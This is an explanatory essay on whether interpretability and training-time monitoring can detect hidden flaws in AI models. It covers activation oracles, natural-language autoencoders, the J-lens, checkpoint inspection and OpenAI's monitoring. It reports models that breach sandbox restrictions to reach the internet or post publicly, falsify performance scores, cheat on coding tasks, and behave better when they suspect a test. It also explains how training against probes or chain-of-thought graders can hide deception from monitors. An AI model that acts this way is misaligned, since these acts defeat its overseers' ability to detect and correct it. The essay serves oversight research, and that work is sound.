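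The 2027 date was Anthropic's goal, and Amodei's own forecast was less ambitious. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5–10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he feared that extremely powerful systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before interpretability was ready.

He did not want governments to make the scan compulsory yet, because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, adopts the MRI comparison and suggests developing standard measures of interpretability, but concedes that it may be too early to do so.

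### What "reliably detect most model problems" could mean

Suppose a model has 90 minor problems, such as occasionally answering in the wrong language, and 10 that could cause serious harm. A scan that found 80 of the minor problems and none of the serious ones would have detected most of the model's problems. To rule out such a scan, the target would need to list the problems and require a separate result for each kind.

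"Reliably" is ambiguous too. One scan might always find six of ten kinds of problem and never the other four, while another might find each kind 60% of the time. Both have an average sensitivity of 60%, but repeating the second scan might reveal all ten kinds if its mistakes are independent, whereas repeating the first would never reveal the four it misses. The phrase also sets no limit on false alarms.

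It is also unclear how much interpretability has to contribute. If a model tells its users obvious lies, anyone who reads the transcripts can detect the problem. A scan is more useful if it finds problems that behavioural tests miss, or finds problems sooner than those tests do.

Finally, nobody can say whether a scan has found most of a model's problems without knowing how many there are. Medical researchers test a scan on patients whose diagnosis they can confirm another way, such as with a biopsy. AI researchers have no comparable way to confirm a hidden objective unless they planted it themselves, and a planted objective may not resemble one that arises in training.

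The comparison also makes the task sound easier than it is. Human bodies have much the same anatomy, so doctors can use a type of scan on a new patient because it worked on thousands of others. Anthropic's newest tools have to be fitted to each model, so success on one model is weaker evidence about the next. But unlike doctors, AI researchers can record every activation exactly, run the same model thousands of times, and change one part of it to see what happens.

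### Turning activations into sentences

Language models that describe another model's activations come closest to producing a readable scan. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced a general-purpose version, the activation oracle, which AuditBench's auditor used. It is trained on question answering, classification, and predicting the text around an activation.

It is hard to tell whether an oracle's answers are based on anything beyond the text the model was reading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct that text from the activations and answer from the reconstruction. Suppose a user mentions her husband and her pregnancy, and the oracle correctly says that the model represents the user as a woman. Anyone who read the conversation could have guessed this. For a more convincing test, researchers could ask the oracle about something the model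 has learned but the text does not reveal, such as a secret they trained into it.

Training an oracle on questions also requires researchers to know the right answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training two language models together. One turns an activation *h* into a written explanation, and the other produces a reconstruction, *ĥ*, from the explanation alone. Training reduces the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². Anthropic later used these NLAs to investigate Mythos 5.

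The rebuilt activations explain 60–80% of the variance in the originals. This suggests that the explanations contain a good deal of information, but not that they are true. The two models could in principle develop a private code, in which a false sentence helps with the reconstruction. To keep the explanations readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on ordinary summaries of text, then penalise the model that writes them for moving too far from its starting point.

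The explanations still contain invented details. One wrongly described the text as containing the words "Wearing my white jacket". These errors usually fit the general theme. For a passage about a dynasty, for example, an explanation might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be right, so researchers look for repeated themes rather than trusting single statements.

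Researchers can easily catch a false claim about the text by checking the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model believes in the same way. They can only see whether such claims become more or less common when they should. For instance, claims that the model suspects a test appear more often in explanations of test transcripts than in explanations of real conversations. This is some evidence that the explanations track the suspicion, but not that any particular explanation is correct.

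Researchers can also edit an explanation, turn the original and edited versions back into activations, and add the difference to the model's own activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", researchers changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, and the model switched to "mouse" or "house" in about half the attempts. This shows that the explanation had captured something that affected the poem, at least some of the time.

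### A diagnosis that the training data confirmed

In Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers had a rare chance to check an explanation against independent evidence. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. When the model answered one prompt in Russian, the NLA explanations suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, an obvious possible cause, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

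In all five conversations the researchers looked at, the model switched to a different language, and the explanations referred to that language well before the model wrote a word of it. This led the researchers to examine the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with answers still in the original language. The model had apparently learned to guess the user's native language and reply in it.

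The faulty data confirm the diagnosis independently of the scan, as a biopsy would. But the problem was already obvious, because the model was answering in Russian. The NLA helped researchers find its cause, whereas Anthropic's target also requires finding problems that nobody has noticed.

An auditing game better shows how far NLAs are from doing that. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic reports giving NLAs to automated auditors investigating the model that was secretly trying to please reward models. The auditors had no access to the data used to plant this motive, and the NLA had not been trained on it, but they identified the motive 12–15% of the time. Auditors without NLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. That is a large improvement, but auditors with NLAs still failed at least 85% of the time, on a small model with a single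 known flaw.

The compute required also limits how much of a model's activity anyone can scan. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it explains. At 300 tokens each, explaining one activation per token of a 100,000-token transcript would take 30 million tokens. Anthropic considers this impractical for whole transcripts of that length and for large-scale monitoring during training.

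### Words the model has not written

Research into how models reason silently produced a tool that needs fewer resources. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for activations that a model could readily put into words. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. They found something with a similar function in Claude but took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

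Their method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations at one token would alter the last layer's activations at that token and every later one. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*. To interpret a set of activations, they multiply it by *J* and convert the result into a score for each word in the model's vocabulary. The scores rank the words by how strongly those activations tend to make the model say them.

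For example, suppose there are only two activations. On average, raising the first by 1 adds 3 to the score for "spider", and raising the second by 1 subtracts 1 from it. Ignoring a rescaling step, activations of 2 and 1 would give "spider" a score of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Averaging across contexts shows what the activations generally make the model more likely to output, not just their effect in one context.

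When Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. The list therefore included a step that Claude was using to reach its answer.

Other steps bypass these patterns. In another experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The model has had a great deal of practice at continuing text and can apparently do it without the pattern. An inspector should worry that a well-practised harmful behaviour might also bypass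 such patterns.

The lens did pick up signs of planted flaws. For the model whose planted flaw was trying to please reward models, "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-ranked words at the start of its answers, even when the question was unrelated, such as 17 times 23. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the flaw. However, Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to look for. An auditor who did not would have seen them listed with "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and might not have thought them important.

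Another model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. As the model began to answer ordinary coding requests, the lens listed words such as "fake" and "secretly". These words were already common in the lens's output after the model was trained on invented documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. They may therefore partly reflect the content of those documents, as well as the model's tendency to cheat.

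The researchers also used the lens in the audit of Opus 4.6. In one test, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the file containing the score instead. While the model typed the false values, the lens listed "manipulation". In the sentence where the model decided to make the edit, the lens listed "realistic", which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) interprets as a likely intention to make the false data look plausible. This is useful evidence about whether the edit was an honest mistake. But the edit was visible in the transcript, so the lens again helped explain a problem that ordinary monitoring could have found.

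Gurnee and colleagues say they are not comfortable claiming that watching these patterns would be enough to monitor a model's alignment. The lens misses automatic behaviour and can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so a plan without a one-word name might not show up clearly. Its lists sometimes make no sense to a human reader, and the researchers do not know why.

### The goal that Anthropic retired

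In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a more modest public goal for interpretability in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety work with target dates. The aim was to use interpretability in its alignment assessments to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives the target date as 1 October. The company was highly confident of achieving the other parts of the goal but only moderately confident about interpretability, partly because applying the techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before its release.

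Anthropic retired the whole goal on 19 October while it reconsidered which goals are most effective for alignment. None of the dated goals left in the Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) concerned interpretability. However, Anthropic said that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all its recent system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and safety tests, included interpretability evidence. It had also tested its alignment arguments on model organisms and published the findings in its risk reports, though less extensively than it had intended.

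The announcement did not quantify how much interpretability had added to behavioural methods. A system card can include a striking finding from a model's activations without showing how many problems the same methods missed. A developer that wanted to resume training could not use the number of system cards with interpretability evidence in place of a detection rate.

### The case for a less ambitious aim

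Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. After disappointing results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards tools for practical tasks. It now judges a method by whether it helps with a particular job.

Nanda took a similar view of the J-lens in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He called the research fantastic, and his team reproduced its main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He wanted to use the lens to audit Google's Gemini models and expected it to be moderately useful, mostly for suggesting explanations he might not have thought of. But he expected many false positives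 and did not think the lens would reliably flag everything important, adding that "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar."

He also gave a reason the lens might miss some concepts. Many parts of a model may use the concept "basketball", so it is efficient for them all to represent it with the same direction in the activations. But if one circuit produces a concept and only one other circuit reads it, the two may represent it in a way the rest of the model doesn't share, and the lens could miss it. A backdoor could work like this, with one part of the network detecting a secret phrase and another responding to it.

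Researchers who keep the ambitious aim can reply that practical tools have the same weakness more severely. A tool that does well on known tasks may still miss a kind of problem nobody has thought to test for, whereas reverse engineering does not depend on guessing the flaw. Gurnee and colleagues think auditors could eventually rely more on the J-lens if it covered more and researchers better understood what it misses. Their work supports investing in basic research, since a study of how models organise information produced a tool that Nanda wants to use.

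Amodei adds that success is not all-or-nothing, because each advance makes it easier to find some problems. This is a good argument for funding the research but a weaker one for a resumption condition that depends on the finished scan, because a judge cannot infer from partial progress how much the present scan would miss. The 2026 evidence fits Nanda's description of these tools as a source of leads better than it fits the comparison with an MRI.

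### A version someone could test

A testable version of Anthropic's target might work as follows. An independent body publishes a list of eight kinds of problem, including deception and power-seeking. For each kind, it collects 29 frontier models or altered copies of them, and confirms by some means other than interpretability that each has the problem. It adds 59 models that have none of the problems. Auditors who do not know which models are which must identify the problem in all 29 cases for at least six of the eight kinds, and those six must include deception and power-seeking. They must not flag any of the 59 problem-free models. They must also do clearly better than a second team given the same amount of time but only the models' behaviour.

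If the cases are independent, these are the numbers needed to support a sensitivity of 90% for each kind and a false-positive rate of 5%. The test would require 291 models, more than five times as many as AuditBench contains. Anthropic's 2026 results cover only a small part of the test.

| Part of the target | What the test would require | Evidence by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Model problems" | A published list of eight kinds | Amodei's examples, but no agreed list |
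| "Most" | Success on at least six kinds, including the two most serious | No count of all the problems in any frontier model |
| "Reliably" | At least 90% of cases found and under 5% of sound models flagged | NLA auditors found one planted motive 12–15% of the time |
| "Detect" | Finding the problem without a visible symptom, and beating a team that sees only behaviour | NLAs beat other tools on that one model |
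| Confirmation | Evidence from outside the model's activations | Faulty training data confirmed the cause of the language switching |

Nobody has measured how often any of these tools detects a serious problem that arose by itself in a frontier model, or how often they attribute a hidden belief or goal to a model that has none. Researchers can't measure the first rate by planting flaws in models, so the independent body would have to collect real cases as developers discover them. Mythos 5 could be the first case. Auditors who had never heard of the PyPI attack could examine the model's activations on ordinary tasks and try to predict what it would do when it found an open internet connection.

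## Inspecting checkpoints while a model is being trained

Investigators could examine Mythos 5 because Anthropic had already trained it, but permission to resume training concerns a model that does not exist yet. If a developer halts a 90-day run on day 30, people want to know whether the model will be safe on day 60 and day 90, but inspectors can use interpretability to examine only the weights from day 30. They could examine the previous model and extrapolate, or the developer could train smaller versions first. The developer could also continue the run in stages, with an inspection at each checkpoint.

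### What each approach assumes

Inspectors who extrapolate from the previous model assume that its successor will have much the same goals and habits. That is plausible if the new run starts from the old weights and changes them little, but less so if the developer changes its training methods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. OpenAI asked a model built to work on its own for very long periods to improve the training of a small language model, and told it to post the results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its restricted environment, then posted the results on the public site GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions, and OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this kind of failure. Even inspectors who had correctly found that the earlier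 models gave up could have been wrong to expect the same of the new one.

Training smaller versions first assumes that a flaw in the large model would also appear, at least faintly, in the small ones. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026, when it carried out smaller runs before its largest. The assumption holds for some flaws, such as emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which models with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Other flaws may require more ability. A small model that cannot tell a test from real use cannot behave well only in tests, so the absence of that flaw in ten such models would be little evidence that the large one lacks it.

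Staged permission assumes that a checkpoint that passes will not become dangerous before the next inspection, or that the developer can contain and reverse the change if it does. Passing on day 10 allows training only until day 20, so inspectors have to predict how the model will change over ten days rather than over a whole generation of models. Outsiders have had access to checkpoints before. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 external testers worked with versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o from different stages of its training. But they were looking for harmful behaviour, and their work was not a condition for continuing the run.

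### Comparing one checkpoint with the next

Seth and Sankarapu propose that evaluators be able to compare a model's internals before and after training. This can be easier than a full inspection, because they need to explain only what has changed. But the comparison doesn't reveal flaws they missed in the earlier version.

Inspectors who are worried about a specific trait, such as flattery, can track it with a persona vector. They build the vector the same way as the simplest deception probe, by subtracting the model's average activations when it doesn't show the trait from its average activations when it does. They then give every checkpoint the same neutral prompts and measure its activations along the vector. If the reading is 0.2 on day 10, 0.3 on day 20 and 1.1 on day 30, something related to flattery probably changed between days 20 and 30.

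Inspectors can also build a deception probe on one checkpoint and use it on later ones, but training may change the direction that represents deception. The earlier two-activation probe, for example, computes the score 2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>. Deceptive answers have average activations of (3, 1), so their average score is 5, while honest answers average 0. If training moved only the deceptive average, to (1, 3), its score would fall to −1, and the probe would rate deceptive answers as more honest than honest ones. A falling score could therefore mean that the model lies less or that the probe has stopped working. Inspectors can tell which by testing the probe on known lies and honest answers at every checkpoint. If it fails, they can refit it, but then they can't compare its new scores directly with the old ones.

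Model diffing compares two checkpoints to find changes that inspectors did not decide in advance to look for. The simplest version applies the same SAE to both checkpoints and ranks the features by how much more active they have become. This can miss a feature that formed between the two checkpoints, because the SAE's dictionary may have no entry for it. Inspectors could train a new SAE for each checkpoint, but the dictionary an SAE learns depends partly on chance, so two SAEs may differ even where the models do not.

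A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both checkpoints together. Each entry has a single strength *f*<sub>i</sub> but two directions, *a*<sub>i</sub> for the earlier checkpoint and *b*<sub>i</sub> for the later one. If *x* and *y* are the activations of the two checkpoints on the same token, a common form of training minimises

‖*x* − Σ*f*<sub>i</sub>*a*<sub>i</sub>‖² + ‖*y* − Σ*f*<sub>i</sub>*b*<sub>i</sub>‖² + λΣ*f*<sub>i</sub>(‖*a*<sub>i</sub>‖ + ‖*b*<sub>i</sub>‖).

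When *a*<sub>i</sub> has almost no length and *b*<sub>i</sub> is long, the feature appears to be new. But it may be a faint old feature, because the penalty on length can shrink a weak direction to zero. Researchers have proposed corrections for problems of this kind.

Developmental interpretability studies how a network's internal structure forms throughout training. Researchers take measurements at many checkpoints and look for periods when the network reorganises. Inspectors could use these measurements to decide when to look more closely, but they would still have to work out whether a change was dangerous.

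### A feature that rose before the behaviour

OpenAI's 2025 study of emergent misalignment provides some evidence that model diffing can give an early warning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions and answers. Some sets contained insecure code or bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and others contained good answers. They then gave each copy 44 prompts, including a question about what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that were malicious or promoted illegal or unethical acts. One copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to get money.

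To find out what had changed, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features at the middle layer of GPT-4o. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active, strengthened each in the original model, and kept the ten with the most control over misalignment. The most powerful, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned copies behave better. The increase in this feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the aligned ones.

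The researchers then varied the share of bad answers in the training data. With health advice, misaligned behaviour appeared once 25% of the answers were bad, and with code it took 75%. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5%, when the copies still scored 0% for misalignment.

This result is promising, but the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each mixture instead of following one model as it got worse. They showed that the feature rose at a lower share of bad data than the behaviour did, but not that it would rise earlier in a single training run. There, the warning might come days before the behaviour or at the same moment. It is also unclear whether the copies trained on 5% bad data had anything wrong with them. The feature may have been an early sign of misalignment, or only a trace of 300 bad examples that would never have affected the model's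 answers to other questions. A developer that halted a run at that level might be responding to a false alarm.

A related experiment gives better evidence that the feature can reveal a problem that a test misses. The researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tasks. It scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but the toxic persona feature was more active than in a copy trained on honest solutions. In other behavioural tests, the model trained on cheating was more deceptive. For instance, it more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have. These tests confirmed the feature's warning, but a developer could have run them without inspecting the feature.

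Wang and colleagues note that their case was easy because they knew what the bad behaviour was, another model could recognise it, and the extra training was short and narrow. They also ranked the features using only the training data, as inspectors might if they did not know what to look for. The toxic persona feature and three features for sarcasm were still in the top 100. But inspectors would need a way to measure harm to show that a feature causes it, and the researchers do not know how well their method would work without one.

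The finding does not seem to be limited to GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open models before and after similar training and found increases in features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time.

Evidence from a frontier run may come from the four outside groups that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, describes the plans. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far and can sample its checkpoints. Apollo Research will also get checkpoints and will examine whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers. Goodfire will use interpretability to monitor training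 runs. It will share what it learns mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but it also intends to publish.

These are plans, and critics doubt that the access is good enough. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes. She adds that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, who could point out what an outsider missed.

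### What OpenAI monitors during a run

OpenAI monitors its models continuously instead of at checkpoints. In the system it described in August 2026, classifiers read a model's activations at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power to examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a pause could come an hour after detection.

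OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. If a company used 1,000 chips to generate a model's answers during reinforcement learning, it would need about 200 more to monitor them. That is a substantial amount of compute, but the monitoring does not delay the training run.

This system has since come to rely less on activations. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* reports that by 29 October, frontier reinforcement-learning runs skipped the activation classifiers and went straight to a reviewer model, which reads the agent's conversation, reasoning and tool use. The article attributes this to the sensitivity of the classifiers, which OpenAI had tuned to catch as much as possible even if they raised false alarms. These runs are the setting closest to a resumption decision, and the first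 check on them now examines text and actions.

Where OpenAI still uses the classifiers as a first filter, it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they pass, because it is still assessing whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. If the classifiers missed a new kind completely, the random check would have a 5% chance of picking up any one instance. After 14 instances, the chance of picking up at least one would exceed half, but the reviewer would still have to recognise the problem.

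The monitoring seems able to catch open misconduct quickly. In September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the attack on Hugging Face with its new monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, over 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face in the original attack. OpenAI already knew how the attack had unfolded when it ran this test, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the result.

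A model with a hidden objective may do nothing that the monitors would flag, so none of this amounts to an inspection for hidden objectives. The monitors can still help decide whether a run should continue. OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* that it tracks misalignment flags across reinforcement learning steps, and that these inform decisions to continue, change or pause a run. But it does not publish a number of flags that would stop a run.

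### A schedule for a 90-day run

Suppose a training run lasts 90 days and inspectors examine a checkpoint every 10 days from day 10 to day 80. If training pauses for three days during each of these eight inspections, the run takes 24 days longer. More frequent inspections would shorten the 10 days of training between inspected checkpoints, but the total time spent on inspections would soon exceed the time spent on training.

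| Interval between inspections | Interim inspections | Days added if training waits | Longest stretch of training unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2 | 6 | 30 days |
| 10 days | 8 | 24 | 10 days |
| 5 days | 17 | 51 | 5 days |
| 1 day | 89 | 267 | 1 day |

If training continues during an inspection, the inspection adds no delay, but its findings are out of date when they arrive. The inspectors would report on the day-20 checkpoint on day 23. By then, a flaw that formed just after day 10 would have been present for almost 13 days, and the developer would lose 13 days of work by going back to the day-10 checkpoint.

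Repeated inspections also make a false alarm more likely. If each of the eight inspections wrongly flags a sound model 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, a sound run has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95<sup>8</sup>). The developer needs a rule for responding to alarms, or it will get used to overruling the inspectors.

Repeated inspections may catch fewer real flaws than their number suggests. Suppose a flaw forms on day 15 and each inspection has a 50% chance of detecting it. If the results were independent, the seven remaining interim inspections would find it over 99% of the time. But inspectors would use the same method on closely related weights, so whatever hid the flaw on day 20 would probably hide it on day 30 too. In the worst case, the chance of finding it stays at 50% however often they look.

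Days may be the wrong unit for scheduling inspections. A LessWrong commentary argued that OpenAI can train GPT-6.1 Astra largely within a week. If so, a ten-day interval between inspections would contain nearly the whole run. A condition could instead require an inspection after a fixed amount of computation, or whenever the model's score on a capability test rises by a set amount.

### Abrupt changes

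Short intervals between inspections help less if a model can change suddenly. The small network that learned modular addition appeared to do this. It memorised its training examples but kept failing on new ones for a long time, then quickly became almost perfect on them. Internally, the method based on rotations had been forming gradually since well before those scores improved, so inspectors could in principle have had plenty of warning. However, researchers knew how to measure the method's growth only because they had already worked out the finished version, and inspectors of a frontier run would not know what was forming.

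A fixed dictionary could help show that something unfamiliar had appeared. If the same SAE reconstructed the activations well on day 20 and badly on day 30, the model would have changed in a way the dictionary could not describe. A large, general change would noticeably raise the reconstruction error, but a rare feature would still barely affect it.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

The stage of training determines how long inspectors can keep using the same tools. A pretraining run starts from random weights, so its earliest checkpoints contain no goals to find. As features form, a dictionary or probe fitted to one checkpoint may soon be useless on later ones. Inspectors would have to refit their tools often and retest them each time, which could take up much of the three days.

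Reinforcement learning starts from a model that already has many features. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on pretraining text because they expected the important representations to form then, and it worked on the copies they had trained further. Findings by Vetter and colleagues support this explanation. They traced the features behind misalignment to web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If later training mostly strengthens features learned in pretraining, inspectors could list the worrying ones before reinforcement learning begins and track them through the run. However, Wang and colleagues caution that longer training may change a model enough to require crosscoders.

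### Risk during the run itself

Reinforcement learning also brings a risk that ordinary pretraining largely lacks, because the model can act while it trains. It may write and run code thousands of times before the next inspection. The model that reached the internet in September was still in training. Inspectors may add to the risk because they need to run the checkpoint, perhaps with tools, to see what it does.

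Granting permission in stages therefore depends on containing the model between inspections. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches its "Critical" threshold, even if it never plans to release the model. In November, OpenAI wrote that it relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain that a model is aligned, and that it now trains frontier models without live internet access. It can also stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

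Going back to an earlier checkpoint restores the weights but does not undo what the model did in the meantime. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post that its long-running model had made, but several other contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

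## What happens to a test once permission to train depends on it

When checkpoints are inspected on a schedule, each failure delays training, so the developer has a strong reason to produce checkpoints that pass. Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, describe how AI leaderboards encourage developers to train to the test. They call this an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a metric stops measuring what matters once it becomes a target. A test that controls permission to train can also mislead because the model detects it, or because the company running it wants to resume training.

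### How a developer gets from a fail to a pass

If a deception probe flags a halted model, the developer could train the model against the probe by rewarding low scores. The model can lower its score by becoming more honest or by representing deception in a way the probe doesn't detect. Both earn the same reward, so training against a detector can remove the warning without fixing the flaw. In the earlier example with two activations, ordinary training happened to shift deceptive answers so that the probe scored them as more honest than honest ones. A reward for low scores would favour such a shift.

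Alternatively, the developer could train 20 versions of the model and submit one that passes. Whether this helps depends on how many of the versions are sound. If 10 are sound, and the probe catches 90% of flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, about 9.5 sound versions and one flawed version will pass. The submitted version then has a 9.5% chance of being flawed, down from 50% before testing. But if all 20 are flawed and the probe's errors are independent, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) that the probe will miss the flaw in at least one version, which the developer would then submit.

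A third response is to find and fix the cause of the problem. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, researchers used explanations of its activations to find badly translated training data. Correcting such data doesn't reward the model for any particular probe reading, so a later scan is still informative. However, a developer that tries 20 fixes and keeps whichever one clears the flag is again choosing among 20 versions. A judge would need to know how many fixes the developer tried, and whether anything besides the probe showed that the one it kept worked.

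### The graders that read the chain of thought

It can be hard to tell whether training has weakened a monitor. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had mistakenly let some of its graders, the language models that score a model's work during reinforcement learning, see the model's chain of thought. If a grader lowers the score because the reasoning contains something alarming, the model may learn to stop writing such things down. OpenAI found the problem when it built a system to detect this kind of training and checked past training runs with it.

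OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little harm. Access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the company's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees. The reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. He saw perhaps a 3% chance that the training had taught them to stop mentioning power-seeking goals, or something similarly worrying.

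Some doubt remains because even a very small effect could matter. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts at a task). Suppose the model mentioned a misaligned goal in one in a thousand of those, and the grader marked it down each time. This would affect only 15 trajectories in every million, too few to change the average scores or the monitorability measure, but the model might still learn not to mention such goals. Its reasoning would probably still include any plan to do damage, so monitors could catch the act, but researchers would have lost evidence about the model's goals.

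OpenAI also ran experiments in which similar pressure did not change other properties of the chain of thought, such as how confident it sounded. Redwood Research found these compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, but thought that mentions of misaligned goals might change more easily. Redwood could not work out how much pressure the models had been under, because the amount of reinforcement learning is commercially sensitive. Someone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively would not be convinced by the published evidence. A judge deciding whether to permit a restart might reasonably take that stricter view, since the developer gains from a favourable answer.

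### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may appear in what the model writes or only in its activations. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) distinguishes this from evaluation invariance, how far a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model that recognised every test would be no problem for inspectors if that recognition never affected its behaviour.

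Anthropic now uses interpretability to measure evaluation awareness. An automated investigator examines the model's internal states during audit conversations, and a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the investigator linked the model's suspicion that it was being tested to a specific choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

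As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The model might have behaved better because it suspected a test, in which case the audit makes it look safer than it is. It might also have taken a risk it would have avoided with real people. The 43% also depends on how often the tools falsely detect suspicion. In 2025, according to G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați”*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed this kind of awareness in about 13% of automated tests, but Anthropic measured it differently, so the two figures can't be used to work out how fast the problem has grown.

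OpenAI's models seem to be moving in the same direction. The GPT-6.2 Astra system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra and a greater ability to evade chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

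### Suppressing the suspicion

Researchers can test whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its results by interfering with that suspicion. They find a direction for it as they would for a persona vector, by comparing activations on prompts that look like tests with activations on prompts that look like real use. Then they rerun the safety tests while pushing the activations away from the "test" end of that direction. They also need a control that pushes equally hard in random directions, because any large disturbance can change a model's behavior.

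In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a harmless habit of adding type hints (notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds) when it was being tested but not in real use. Changing the model's activations made it write code as if it were in real use, even when the prompt contained a cue that it had learned always meant a test. The researchers found the direction in which to shift the activations using a copy of the model from before this training, so they did not need examples of the habit.

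Anthropic did a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. When researchers suppressed representations related to being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. Its good behaviour in the ordinary tests therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising them as tests.

These experiments rely on interpretability, because suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested requires first finding that suspicion in its activations. They also weaken the case for trusting purely behavioural tests. Suppose a model commits no sabotage in 200 ordinary tests, but commits it in 12 of 200 with the suspicion suppressed and in 1 of 200 with a random disturbance to its activations. The perfect score would then be poor evidence of how the model behaves in real use, and inspectors would have learned this only by changing its activations.

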